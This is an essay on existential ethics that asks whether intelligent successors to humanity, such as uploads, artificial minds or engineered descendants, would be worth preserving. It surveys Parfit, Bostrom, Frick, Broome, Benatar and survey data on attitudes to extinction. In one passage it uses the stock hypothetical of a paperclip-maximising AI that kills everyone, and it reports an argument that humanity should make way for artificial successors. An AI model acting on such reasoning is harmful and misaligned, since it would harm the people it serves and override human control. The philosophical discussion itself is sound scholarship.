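# Do We Have Reason to Preserve Intelligent Successors to Humanity?

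## What would count as a successor to humanity?

Humans, like every other species, will probably die out or change into something else. Other intelligent beings may live on when that happens, such as our own altered descendants, minds that run on computers, some later animal on Earth, or aliens who never heard of us. Philosophers in a young field study whether their survival would have value, whether anyone has a duty to secure it, and whether it matters that the survivors be human. Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls this field existential ethics, the study of what would be good or bad, right or wrong, about human extinction. The field is young because hardly anyone in the West thought humans could go extinct until the nineteenth century. Most people pictured nature as a complete and eternal "Great Chain of Being" from which no species could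 disappear, and Christians expected another world to follow the end of this one. The French naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited this picture of nature in the early 1800s, but philosophers began to examine the rival views on the ethics of extinction systematically only around 2015.

Suppose that some centuries from now the last human being has died peacefully of old age, but conscious machines that earlier generations built live on. They do physics, write songs, quarrel and make up, and keep friendships that last longer than any human life. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns discusses a similar case and makes the machines' lives look enviable, with no disease, no physical pain, and plenty of time for "robot games and leisure". A biologist counting living humans would say that humanity is over. Several of the philosophers who worry most about human extinction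 would say that it is not, though they could agree with the biologist on every fact of the case.

People who mean different things by "humanity" will keep giving different answers, so the more neutral word "successor" is useful. A successor is an intelligent being or population that lives on after *Homo sapiens* has ended or lost its leading place, whether or not it descends from us. A successor lineage is a line of such beings that continues over generations, with later ones linked to earlier ones by descent, design or inherited culture.

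### Kinds of successor

A being can have one or more of those ties. It is tied to us by descent if it has human ancestors, by design if humans made or altered it, and by culture if it has learned our languages, sciences, stories or habits.

- A species that evolves from *Homo sapiens* by natural selection has human ancestors in an unbroken line. Unless civilisation collapses on the way, it has our culture too. Nobody designs it.
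- Engineered descendants add design to descent. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, imagines genetic engineers producing a new "posthuman" species within one or two generations, perhaps with brains connected to the internet and no death from old age, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out.
- Uploads are minds that someone has transferred from a brain to a computer, which then emulates what the brain did. If the transfer preserved memories, skills, values and consciousness, the tie would be closer than that between parent and child. The upload might be the same person, or would at least think so.
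- Artificial minds, built from scratch, have no human ancestors. They have our design and, if they learn from what people have written and said, our culture. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them our "artificial progeny".
- Uplifted animals are apes or dolphins, say, whose intelligence humans have raised to something like our own level. They descend from their own kind but owe their minds to our design, and probably learn our culture.
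- A later Earth species might become intelligent unaided, long after we are gone. It would share a remote ancestor with us and could inherit only what it managed to dig up.
- Aliens have no tie to us at all, barring a stray probe or broadcast.

We can tell little about how much a successor resembles us from how closely it is tied to us. Aliens with families, jokes and funerals might be easier to recognise as fellows than machines we built ourselves.

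### Five definitions of humanity

The simplest definition is biological: humanity is *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last member of the species dies. Even on this definition, humanity outlives each of its members. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which lasts only as long as new trees replace those that die. To extend her comparison, the new trees may belong to another species, as when oak replaces birch, and people still call it the same forest. Much of the dispute over definitions is about how far humanity could change in this way and still exist.

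Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped establish the study of existential risk, allows that humanity's successors could be very different from us. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a later paper, he used the same phrase to define humanity and argued that the biological concept of a species need not match anything we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, he argued, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

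In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They use "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including descendants that belong to another species or are not biological. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses moral agency as the criterion, meaning the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. He speaks of humans because they are the only beings that we know of with that capacity. If we ever "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he would include them in the term.

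Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and keeps the bodies in because the kinship we feel with our own kind matters to us. Taken literally, the five definitions give these answers to the question whether humanity would continue in a given successor:

| Successor | *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
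| Species evolved from us | No | Yes | Yes, if of comparable moral status | Yes, if moral agents | No |
| Engineered descendants | No, once they form a new species | Yes | Yes, if of comparable moral status | Yes, if moral agents | No, once they form a new species |
| Uploads | No | Yes | Yes, if of comparable moral status | Yes, if moral agents | No |
| Artificial minds | No | Yes | Yes, if of comparable moral status and if "descendants" covers what we build | Yes, if moral agents | No |
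| Uplifted animals | No | Yes | Doubtful: they are not our offspring | Yes, if moral agents | No |
| Later Earth species, unaided | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Aliens | No | No | No | No | No |

The machines of the opening case count as humanity for Bostrom. They also count for Ord if they are moral agents, and for Greaves and MacAskill if they have moral status. A being can meet one of these conditions without the other. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but no moral agency. A machine might conceivably weigh moral reasons with great skill and feel nothing. Ord could then count it as part of humanity, while Greaves and MacAskill would exclude it if they took moral status to depend on feeling.

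Only Bostrom's definition covers an intelligent species that evolves here without our help, fifty million years from now. This is a little strange, because such a species, descended from raccoons for example, would have hardly more of a tie to us than aliens would. If intelligence is what matters, aliens ought to count too. A defender could reply that the definition identifies whose future is at stake in our present decisions and doesn't rank anyone's worth. That seems fair, but it means the definition can't be used to decide which successors would be worth having. The bottom row shows this more clearly, since aliens fail all five tests but could have every quality for which Ord or Greaves and MacAskill would count a machine as a successor.

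The differences matter outside academic debate because they are easy to miss. Torres points out that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other would be content, or even pleased, to see a superior species replace it.

### When the species lives on

The purely biological definition and Finneron-Burns's give the same result for every case in the table, but they differ on cases in which human beings survive. Finneron-Burns describes three such cases, all meant to show that a species can persist after what people value in it is gone.

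In the case Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. The species is not extinct. A classical total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, must say this is better than extinction, at least if the survivors' lives are good on balance. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and that people who work to prevent extinction would take little comfort in hearing that a few happy people had survived. She concedes that nobody can say how many humans make a humanity, just as nobody can say how many grains make a heap.

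The Stupid Virus is a hypothetical plague that takes away the power to reason. Billions of *Homo sapiens* may survive, but without complex language, art, music or science. Anyone who thinks extinction would be terrible because it would end human achievement has no reason on that basis to prefer this outcome, which ends it too. On Bostrom's definition, taken literally, the victims no longer count as humanity because they are not intelligent life.

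In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Extinction might come as a relief. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has ended in this case too, because flourishing is part of what humanity is.

Finneron-Burns's verdict on the virus is persuasive, but her verdict on universal misery is much less so. In Hell on Earth, it is natural to say that humanity has survived and is suffering horribly. If the tyranny fell after a century, we would say that humanity was recovering, hardly that a new humanity had come into being. Finneron-Burns distinguishes two roles that flourishing might play, as part of what makes humanity exist or as part of what makes it valuable. She attributes to Johann Frick the view that we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state and not merely to continue,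 and notes that this view fits either role. But the second role alone is enough to explain why we recoil from the case, and it still counts the people who are suffering as members of humanity, with a claim on anyone who could help them.

Frick also imagines humans continuing in separate generations, each starting from nothing and unaware that the previous one existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If he is right, some of the continuity that people tend to attribute to biological descent comes from culture. Machines that read our books and continued our sciences would have a cultural connection to earlier humans that these isolated generations lack.

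### Kinds and stages of extinction

If humans can disappear while successors remain, we also need to distinguish kinds of extinction. Torres identifies at least six, of which three matter here. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, with or without successors. Final extinction is terminal extinction without successors. Normative extinction occurs when our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

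Torres uses the familiar example of an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everybody to use the atoms in their bodies. *Homo sapiens* then undergoes terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI succeeds us. On most views the AI is a worthless successor, so this is also normative extinction. If the machines in the opening case are as conscious and as good company as described, they bring about neither final nor normative extinction. What a successor must be like to prevent normative extinction is a large question in its own right.

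Torres draws these distinctions while attacking a group of technologists and longtermists who, on Torres's account, care only about final and normative extinction and would not mourn *Homo sapiens* at all. This accusation goes further than some of the quoted texts. Bostrom says that changing into another species need not be a catastrophe, but someone can believe that and still think it monstrous to kill the people now alive. The terms are useful whether or not the accusation is fair.

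A second division, drawn by Torres, is between Going Extinct, the process of dying out, and Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic killed everyone. One may have in mind only the suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short, while the other may think it worse still that nobody will live afterwards. The first holds an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only in so far as Going Extinct is bad. The second holds a further-loss view, on which the absence of later generations is an additional loss. If everyone freely decided to have no children and the last people died contented, nothing bad would have happened on an equivalence view, but on a further-loss view there would still be a loss, possibly an enormous one. Pro-extinctionists hold a third view, that a world without us would be better than one in which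 we continue.

Successors complicate this picture because they would still exist after a terminal extinction that is not final. For the equivalence theorist, their existence makes no difference to how bad our extinction was, except perhaps by consoling the dying. For the further-loss theorist, it can make a very large difference, depending on what the further loss is. Successors might make up for the loss of future happy lives or future science, but not for the loss of future humans.

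### Value, duty and who will exist

Whether successors could make up for the loss of humanity also depends on the kind of value lost. A thing has instrumental value if it is useful for something else, as a vaccine is useful for health, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently argued for reasons to prevent extinction that go beyond the welfare of future people and rest partly on the final value of humanity itself. Whether a successor could carry on that value depends on how we define humanity. If the value belongs to our species as such, no machine can carry it on. But the special features of humanity that Frick lists are capacities a successor could also have, such as complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the making of art and science.

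An outcome can be good without anyone having a duty to bring it about. Another symphony as fine as Mozart's last would make the world better, but nobody does wrong by failing to write it. Similarly, someone could think it splendid if intelligent life lasted another billion years, yet deny that we owe it to anyone to make that happen. Someone else might believe that we owe it to our ancestors to continue what they began, as one keeps a promise to the dead, without believing that doing so makes the world better.

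Duties to future beings face a difficulty that Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Which people exist depends on who meets whom and when they conceive. If a couple conceived a month later, they would have a different child. Any large policy changes millions of such meetings, so after a few generations the people living under it are not the people who would have lived without it. If our generation squanders the Earth's resources, people in 2400 might lead hard lives that are still worth living. They could not complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have existed if we had been prudent, but most of us still think that we would have chosen badly.

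With successors, the problem can arise without a long chain of accidental meetings, because the choice can be directly between one kind of being and another. Suppose engineers can create either a population of contented, long-lived minds or an equally large population of anxious, short-lived ones whose lives are only just worth living, and they create the anxious ones because it is cheaper. The anxious minds have lost nothing by this, and the contented minds do not exist to be wronged. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so it is hard to see what was worse about the engineers' choice as far as their creatures are concerned. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, so the engineers plainly chose the worse outcome. Most people agree with the total view about this case. But the total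 view also implies that a happy life nobody ever creates counts as a loss, even though no one has lost it.

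## What is lost if no one lives in the future?

The best-known case for a further loss comes from Parfit (1984). *Reasons and Persons* compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank peace first and the war that kills everyone last. Parfit asks whether the difference is greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. He expected most people to choose the first two, since nearly all the deaths occur between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater".

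His reason was how long civilisation could last. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild civilisation and continue that history.

Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. He cites Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, as holding that the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. In *The Methods of Ethics*, however, Sidgwick was discussing a universal refusal to have children, which he thought would be the greatest of crimes from a utilitarian standpoint even though nobody in the example dies early. The other group cares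 little about the sum of happiness but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and believes that the highest achievements of these kinds are still to come.

Happiness, science and justice do not obviously require *Homo sapiens*, and Parfit's later wording allows for this. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) hopes for great achievements by "future humans, or supra-humans". He adds that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, it matters even more whether we shall have "descendants or successors" over the coming billions of years. He doesn't say what kind of successors he means. In a late essay, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) uses "our successors" simply to mean later people, so the word alone doesn't show that he had machines or other species in mind. But his adding "successors" to "descendants" suggests that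 he didn't mean only our offspring.

### The total view with numbers

On the total view, Parfit's judgement follows from simple arithmetic. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people were yet to come. He assumed that a steady population of five billion, each living about a century, would be replaced 100,000 times over ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species.

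Suppose that every life, present or future, is worth one unit of well-being, and that each death in the war counts as the loss of a whole unit. This exaggerates the loss to the victims, who have already lived part of their lives, but it doesn't change the result.

| Outcome | Present people who live on | Future people | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 8 billion | 500 trillion | 500.008 trillion |
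| War kills 99% | 80 million | 500 trillion | 500.00008 trillion |
| War kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from peace to the smaller war means a loss of 7.92 billion units, and moving from the smaller war to the larger one means a further loss of a little over 500 trillion, about 63,000 times as much. Parfit would still be right that the second loss is greater even if Sagan's estimate were a thousand times too high.

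The table's figures depend on the survivors recovering fully, and this assumption matters more than the size of Sagan's number. If the 80 million survivors had only a 30% chance of rebuilding, and the long future were lost if they failed, the smaller war would eliminate 70% of the future in expectation. Going from the smaller war to the larger one would eliminate only the remaining 30%. This second step is the bigger one only if recovery is more likely than not. So someone who accepts the total view but doubts that the survivors would recover could side with the majority against Parfit. The calculation also assumes that future lives are good on average. If they were bad, the total view would rank extinction as the best outcome.

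The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the future people are made of. Suppose the war kills everyone alive and 500 trillion conscious machines follow, with lives as good as ours would have been. The world then loses 8 billion units instead of 500.008 trillion, which is 0.0016% as much. If the machines' lives were just 1% better than ours, they would add another 5 trillion units, more than 600 times the loss from the deaths in the war. On the total view, this outcome would be better than peace. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should make way for artificial successors because their lives could be better than ours.

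Someone can accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes and still hold that nobody may kill eight billion people to reach the best one. Even so, it is hard to believe that the killing of everyone alive could be a negligible part of what makes any outcome bad.

Successors would more plausibly make up for part of the loss. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines a future with no human organisms but many billions of minds in computers. These minds are descended from scans of human brains and have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. He expects many of us to think this future very different in value from extinction as we usually picture it.

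### Does an extra happy life make the world better?

The total view assumes that adding happy lives makes the world better, and many people doubt this. In the case that opens Parfit's late essay, everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. On the total view, this is almost as bad as a war that kills everyone, because both prevent 500 trillion future lives. Yet many people would see nothing terrible in it. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the thought behind this reaction by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

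The public seems undecided about whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans to answer this question on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better). The average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint.

The person-affecting view, which one might use to defend neutrality, faces the non-identity problem. In an example from Parfit's late work, Clare can either conceive a child now who will have a good life but die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most of us think she ought to wait, even though conceiving now would be worse for no one.

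Clare's case counts against the person-affecting view, but it doesn't establish the premise that the total view needs, because Clare will have one child either way. Someone could agree that, if there are future people, it is better for happier people to exist than less happy ones, and still doubt that it is better for more people to exist. Parfit treats these as separate questions and calls the one about numbers harder. Late in his career, he proposed a "wide" person-affecting principle, on which we can benefit people by causing them to exist, although they would have lost nothing if we had not.

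The philosopher John Broome attacked neutrality itself. Mogensen sets out his argument with small numbers, which stand for the well-being in a whole life:

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

Suppose first that "neutral" means that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then B and C are each exactly as good as A, so they are equally good. But the same two people exist in B and C, and C is better for one of them and worse for neither, so B and C can't be equally good.

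A defender of neutrality can say instead that the larger world is neither better than the smaller one, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This avoids the contradiction, but D and E raise another problem. By neutrality, D is not worse than A. E is better than D, because the same two people exist and well-being is both higher in total and perfectly equal. So E can't be worse than A either, for if A were better than E, it would also be better than D. Yet E differs from A only in that the first person is worse off, which is bad, and the second person exists, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral addition has cancelled the bad change. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up bad things.

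Greedy neutrality looks worse when the additional people are successors. If a single human has a well-being of 5 and we add nine machines at 0.1 each, neutrality implies that the world is no worse. A world in which all ten have a well-being of 1 would be better than this one, because the total is 10 rather than 5.9 and everyone is equal. So it would also be no worse than the world in which the human lived alone at 5, even though she has lost four-fifths of her well-being. Many people are drawn to neutrality because they care about those who exist and not about those who merely might. It would be odd if they then could not say that ruining the lives of existing people to make room for new ones makes things worse.

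Broome concludes that neutrality is false. Several of his critics instead reject the principle that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Frick tries to avoid Broome's conclusion by making the ranking of outcomes depend on which options are available. Mogensen replies that such outcomes could also come about naturally, without anyone choosing between options.

Mogensen shows that if neutrality is greedy, someone who thinks it bad to add miserable lives but neutral to add happy ones need not welcome extinction, because the happy lives can swallow up the badness of the miserable ones. Philosophers have often argued that she must welcome it, since any long future will contain some miserable people and the happy ones will count for nothing. Happy lives can also swallow up good things. Someone who is neutral about them but wants humanity to survive for another reason, such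 as the value of art, therefore can't simply add that value to a neutral quantity and conclude that survival is better.

Even on a person-affecting view, a lot could be lost if no one lives in the future. A 2019 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium raises three possibilities: life extension, contact with distant aliens, and cases of fission, in which one person divides into several. If people now alive could live for thousands of years, early extinction would deprive them of those years. Something similar holds for uploads if an upload is the same person as the original, or if several copies are all continuations of that person.

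### Other ways of counting

One can reject neutrality without accepting the total view, which many reject because it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. The view therefore implies that a flourishing humanity would be worse than a large enough number of successor machines that felt only faint contentment for a short while.

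Critical-level views avoid this result by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's well-being before adding up the total. If the critical level is 10, a life with a well-being of 5 counts as minus 5, even though it is good for the person who lives it. Mogensen applies this to a future the economist Robin Hanson predicts, in which emulated minds do most of the world's work through "spurs", copies of themselves that last for minutes or hours. If the spurs are fairly happy, the total view counts each of them as a gain. On a critical-level view they would be a moral catastrophe, because such short lives would almost certainly fall below the critical level.

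Mogensen also describes a version of the total view that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower pleasures, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. On this view, no number of successors with only lower pleasures could match a single human life with higher goods, but successors who also had higher goods would count in full.

Average views rank outcomes by average well-being, so successors improve the world only if their lives are better than the average so far. Parfit objected that whether a couple should have a child would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The average also includes wild animals, which make up most of the creatures that have ever had well-being, and some philosophers suspect that their lives contain more suffering than happiness. If so, the average so far may be below zero, and successors with mildly miserable lives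 could improve the world by raising it.

Fanciullo argues that humanity's future is good only because of the number and quality of the lives in it. His opponents believe that something else adds to its value, such as the final value Frick finds in humanity. Fanciullo asks them how much it adds. He imagines an endless future in which every life is barely worth living, and assumes that this is better than extinction. He then replaces the lives, one at a time, with lives that are barely not worth living. If only well-being counts, the future stops being better than extinction exactly when total well-being reaches zero.

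If the additional value stops making a difference one life after that point, it is worth no more than the gap between one barely good life and one barely bad one, which is very little for the final value of humanity. If it continues to matter further along the series, its defenders have to say where it stops, and any answer seems arbitrary. They might say that across some range the future and extinction are only roughly equal in value, as Einstein and Bach might be in genius. Fanciullo replies that they must still say where rough equality ends.

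This difficulty is real, but everybody who values more than one thing has it. Most people can't say exactly how much safety a given amount of liberty is worth, but they don't conclude that either is worthless. Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown that the additional value is unreal, only that nobody has a principled way to weigh it. He also starts by assuming that a future of barely good lives is better than none, which Narveson denies.

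### A loss with no one to suffer it

An equivalence theorist can accept the total view's arithmetic and still deny that the result is a loss. If the 500 trillion are never conceived, they are deprived of nothing, and no one will be around to miss them. We seem to think this way on a small scale, since nobody grieves for the children that a contented childless couple never had. Parfit rejected this view but thought it "not obviously mistaken".

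The equivalence view is also compatible with serious concern about extinction. Nearly every way humanity might realistically die out soon would be violent, and an equivalence theorist can regard such an extinction as the worst thing that has ever happened.

If successors follow us, the equivalence view has a clear advantage over the total view. On the total view, 500 trillion happy machines would make up for nearly everything lost in our violent end. An equivalence theorist holds that no amount of future happiness would make up for our deaths, because the dead are exactly as badly off whether or not anyone comes after them. She can still care how the machines fare once they exist.

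The view is hard to accept in peaceful cases such as Parfit's thousand childless years, because it implies that nothing is lost even if the alternative was a billion years of happiness, discovery and friendship. People who feel that something has been lost need not accept the total view.

### Better without us?

David Benatar, whose argument Mogensen examines, holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Every life therefore has disadvantages and no advantages compared with never existing. Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or any other conscious life. His asymmetry would explain why most of us think it wrong to have a child who would live in agony, but not wrong to decline to have a happy one. He also suspects that people overrate how well their lives are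 going.

Benatar concedes that a life with some pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Mogensen replies by comparing such a life, with a well-being of 1 in each of two periods, to a life that has 5 in the first period and minus 1 in the second. The second life seems better for the person who lives it, because the much greater happiness outweighs a little pain. But if it is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, then it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth going through some pain for the sake of greater happiness at another time. This seems to be a decisive objection to his argument as it stands.

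Benatar's conclusion applies to conscious successors as much as to us. On his view, even uploads whose lives were blissful except for occasional, brief suffering would be better off never existing. But his concession exempts minds that could not suffer at all. As far as their own lives were concerned, a universe full of them would be no worse than an empty one.

A second pro-extinctionist argument is harder to dismiss because it could hold even if human lives are wonderful. The philosopher Todd May, as Mogensen reports, suggests that our extinction might be desirable because we torment so many animals and will probably torment more. In 2007 the United States alone produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens, birds bred for meat that spend much of their short lives lying in soiled litter. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animals, though the agricultural economists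 Norwood and Lusk examined the conditions and judged that broiler farms do not cause suffering on a large scale. If the pessimists are right, a person could love humanity and still suspect that the harm we do to animals outweighs the good in human lives.

Human extinction could be good or bad for wild animals. Numbers of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% over about forty years, and without us they would probably recover. That supports May if wild animals have good lives, but counts against him if most of them starve or get eaten soon after birth. Mogensen adds that only our descendants could protect life on Earth when the brightening Sun threatens to end it in about a billion years.

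May objects to what humans do, so whether his argument counts against successors depends on what they would do. His objection would not apply to machines that had no use for meat and left animals alone. His reasoning would then favour replacing us with them over either our survival or a planet with neither humans nor successors. Successors who treated weaker minds as we treat chickens would be no better than we are, and if there were more of them, they might be much worse.

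Parfit replied to pessimists of every kind that their view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that later people would be able to prevent most suffering. That gives us a reason to hope. But Mogensen points out, about a similar remark of Parfit's, that the fact that our descendants might make the future very good does not mean they will.

### Do people share Parfit's judgement?

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him about the two wars, and Schubert and colleagues tested his guess. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and reduced the smaller death toll from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would be easier to believe in. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers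 counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The control group read only the bare outcomes. Another group read about zebras dying instead of humans, and another about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. A fourth group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the "utopia" version, survivors of the smaller catastrophe recover, and their descendants live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many participants, among those who gave the expected ranking, found extinction uniquely bad:

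| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students, and 71 people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and groups concerned with existential risk. In the two public samples and among the students, every difference from the control group was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample, which narrowly missed the usual threshold.

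Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the immediate victims and forget the long term, and the zebra, sterility and reminder versions mostly support this. Their evidence that people care about how good the future would be is less clear. The utopia version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the other versions did not mention, so some of the 77% may have been responding to that loss rather than to the loss of happy future people. Since recovery matters so much to the comparison, people in the control group who doubted that civilisation would recover could also have given the majority answer without neglecting the future.

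In a later set of surveys, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more simply whether extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese participants called it bad, as did 66% of a second American sample of 251. Between 6% and 9% in each sample called it good, and the remaining fifth or quarter said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The question described extinction as a world in which no human being would ever live again, so participants who dreaded the loss of human progress couldn't say whether it would comfort them if machines continued it.

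## Is intelligent life worth preserving for its own sake?

The loss of human progress, which participants in those surveys counted among the worst things about extinction, is not a loss of well-being to anyone in particular. People may regret it as they would regret the loss of a language or a coral reef, because they think something valuable has gone out of the world. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks that such a response can be correct. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal, much as the total view implies. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. His argument has three steps:

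1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its unique capacities, which for Frick include rational thought and a sense of history as well as language, morality, art and science.
2. The fitting response to a thing with final value is to cherish, respect and protect it. None of these attitudes requires us to want more things of the same kind.
3. So we have reason to keep humanity going, but its final value gives us no reason to make it more numerous.

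If the argument works, someone can agree with Narveson that we should be neutral about making happy people and still want humanity to last.

### All at once or one after another

Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that is not also a reason to add more people to each century. Finneron-Burns illustrates the difference with a case in which many trillions of people could either exist all at once and then go extinct, or exist over a much longer time. Suppose that 50 trillion people on thousands of planets all live in the same century, and then humanity goes extinct. In the alternative, 5,000 generations of 10 billion people live over half a million years. If all the lives are equally good, then on the total view the two histories are equally good. Anyone who thinks the longer history is better needs another reason, and Frick's is that humanity itself lasts longer.

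But people might prefer the long history for other reasons. In the crowded century, all 50 trillion people belong to the last generation and have nobody to pass anything on to, while in the long history only 10 billion do. It is hard to imagine that lives in the crowded century would be just as good, even if we stipulate that they are. Science and art also build up over generations, so the long history would probably reach discoveries that the crowded century never would. A person who cared only about those discoveries could prefer the long history without thinking that humanity itself had any value.

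Frick's isolated generations know nothing of one another, so they could never build up knowledge in this way. Finneron-Burns suggests that they lack a connection to past and future people and knowledge of what those people have done. Yet each generation, taken alone, could have nearly every capacity on Frick's list. Its members talk, reason, sing, and treat each other well or badly. If the case still seems to lack much of humanity's value, some of that value must lie in how the generations are related, not only in what individual people can do.

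### Does valuing a thing mean wanting it to last?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. It would be odd to value a friendship or a library and see no reason to keep it going. Scheffler applies this to humanity. As Fanciullo reports, he believes that the value of humanity itself gives us "attachment-independent" reasons to extend the chain of human generations indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish. Scheffler also thinks we have reasons based on our attachments, including the damage that the prospect of extinction would do to our own lives.

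Valuing something doesn't always mean wanting it to last. A reader can love a novel and be glad that it ends. Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, but works of art differ in this respect. Admirers of a painting want it to survive for as long as possible, while admirers of a sonata don't want the performance to go on forever. A defender of Frick could say that a sonata ends because its composer wrote an ending, and that nobody has written one for humanity. Dying out this century would interrupt most of what we are doing. That is a good reason not to die out now, but it would be a weaker one in some remote age when people had finished everything they cared to do.

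Neither Frick nor Scheffler wants humanity to survive in all circumstances. Frick says that our reason to preserve it would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if future lives were not worth living. If bad lives outweigh the value of humanity, he has to say how many bad lives it takes, and Fanciullo argues that any answer would be arbitrary. If bad lives cancel that value, no value remains to weigh against them. Similarly, a promise extracted at gunpoint creates no duty to keep it, so there is no duty to weigh against the wrong of the threat.

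*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) takes up this distinction between "outright" views, which the recent objections do weaken, and "conditional" views, many of which can avoid the objections entirely. But a simple conditional view has an awkward result. Suppose humanity has great final value as long as total well-being is not negative, and none otherwise. Then, at the borderline, a single life that turned out slightly bad instead of slightly good would eliminate all of that value. A defender could say that the value declines gradually as lives get worse, but would then have to say how fast. Defenders also have to say how great the value is in good futures. Mogensen points out that people who are sure that survival is good may still need to know how good it is to decide how much effort to devote to preventing extinction rather than to other things.

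### The Sphinx and the forest

Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's claim about protecting without multiplying is ambiguous between "humanity" and "humans". If the valuable thing is humanity, meaning all human beings together, wanting more of it makes no sense because there can only be one. Even humans on separate planets would make up a single humanity. If the valuable things are individual humans, the claim makes sense but allows too much, since we could respect every living human, create no more, and let the species die out. Frick told Finneron-Burns that he does not intend this conclusion.

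Finneron-Burns agrees with Frick that we can want to protect a thing without wanting more like it. We can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to survive without wanting a second Sphinx, and she adds that its uniqueness may be part of its value. But the Sphinx can last for thousands of years with repairs, whereas people die. She therefore thinks her example of a forest is the better comparison, because we can preserve humanity only by adding new people.

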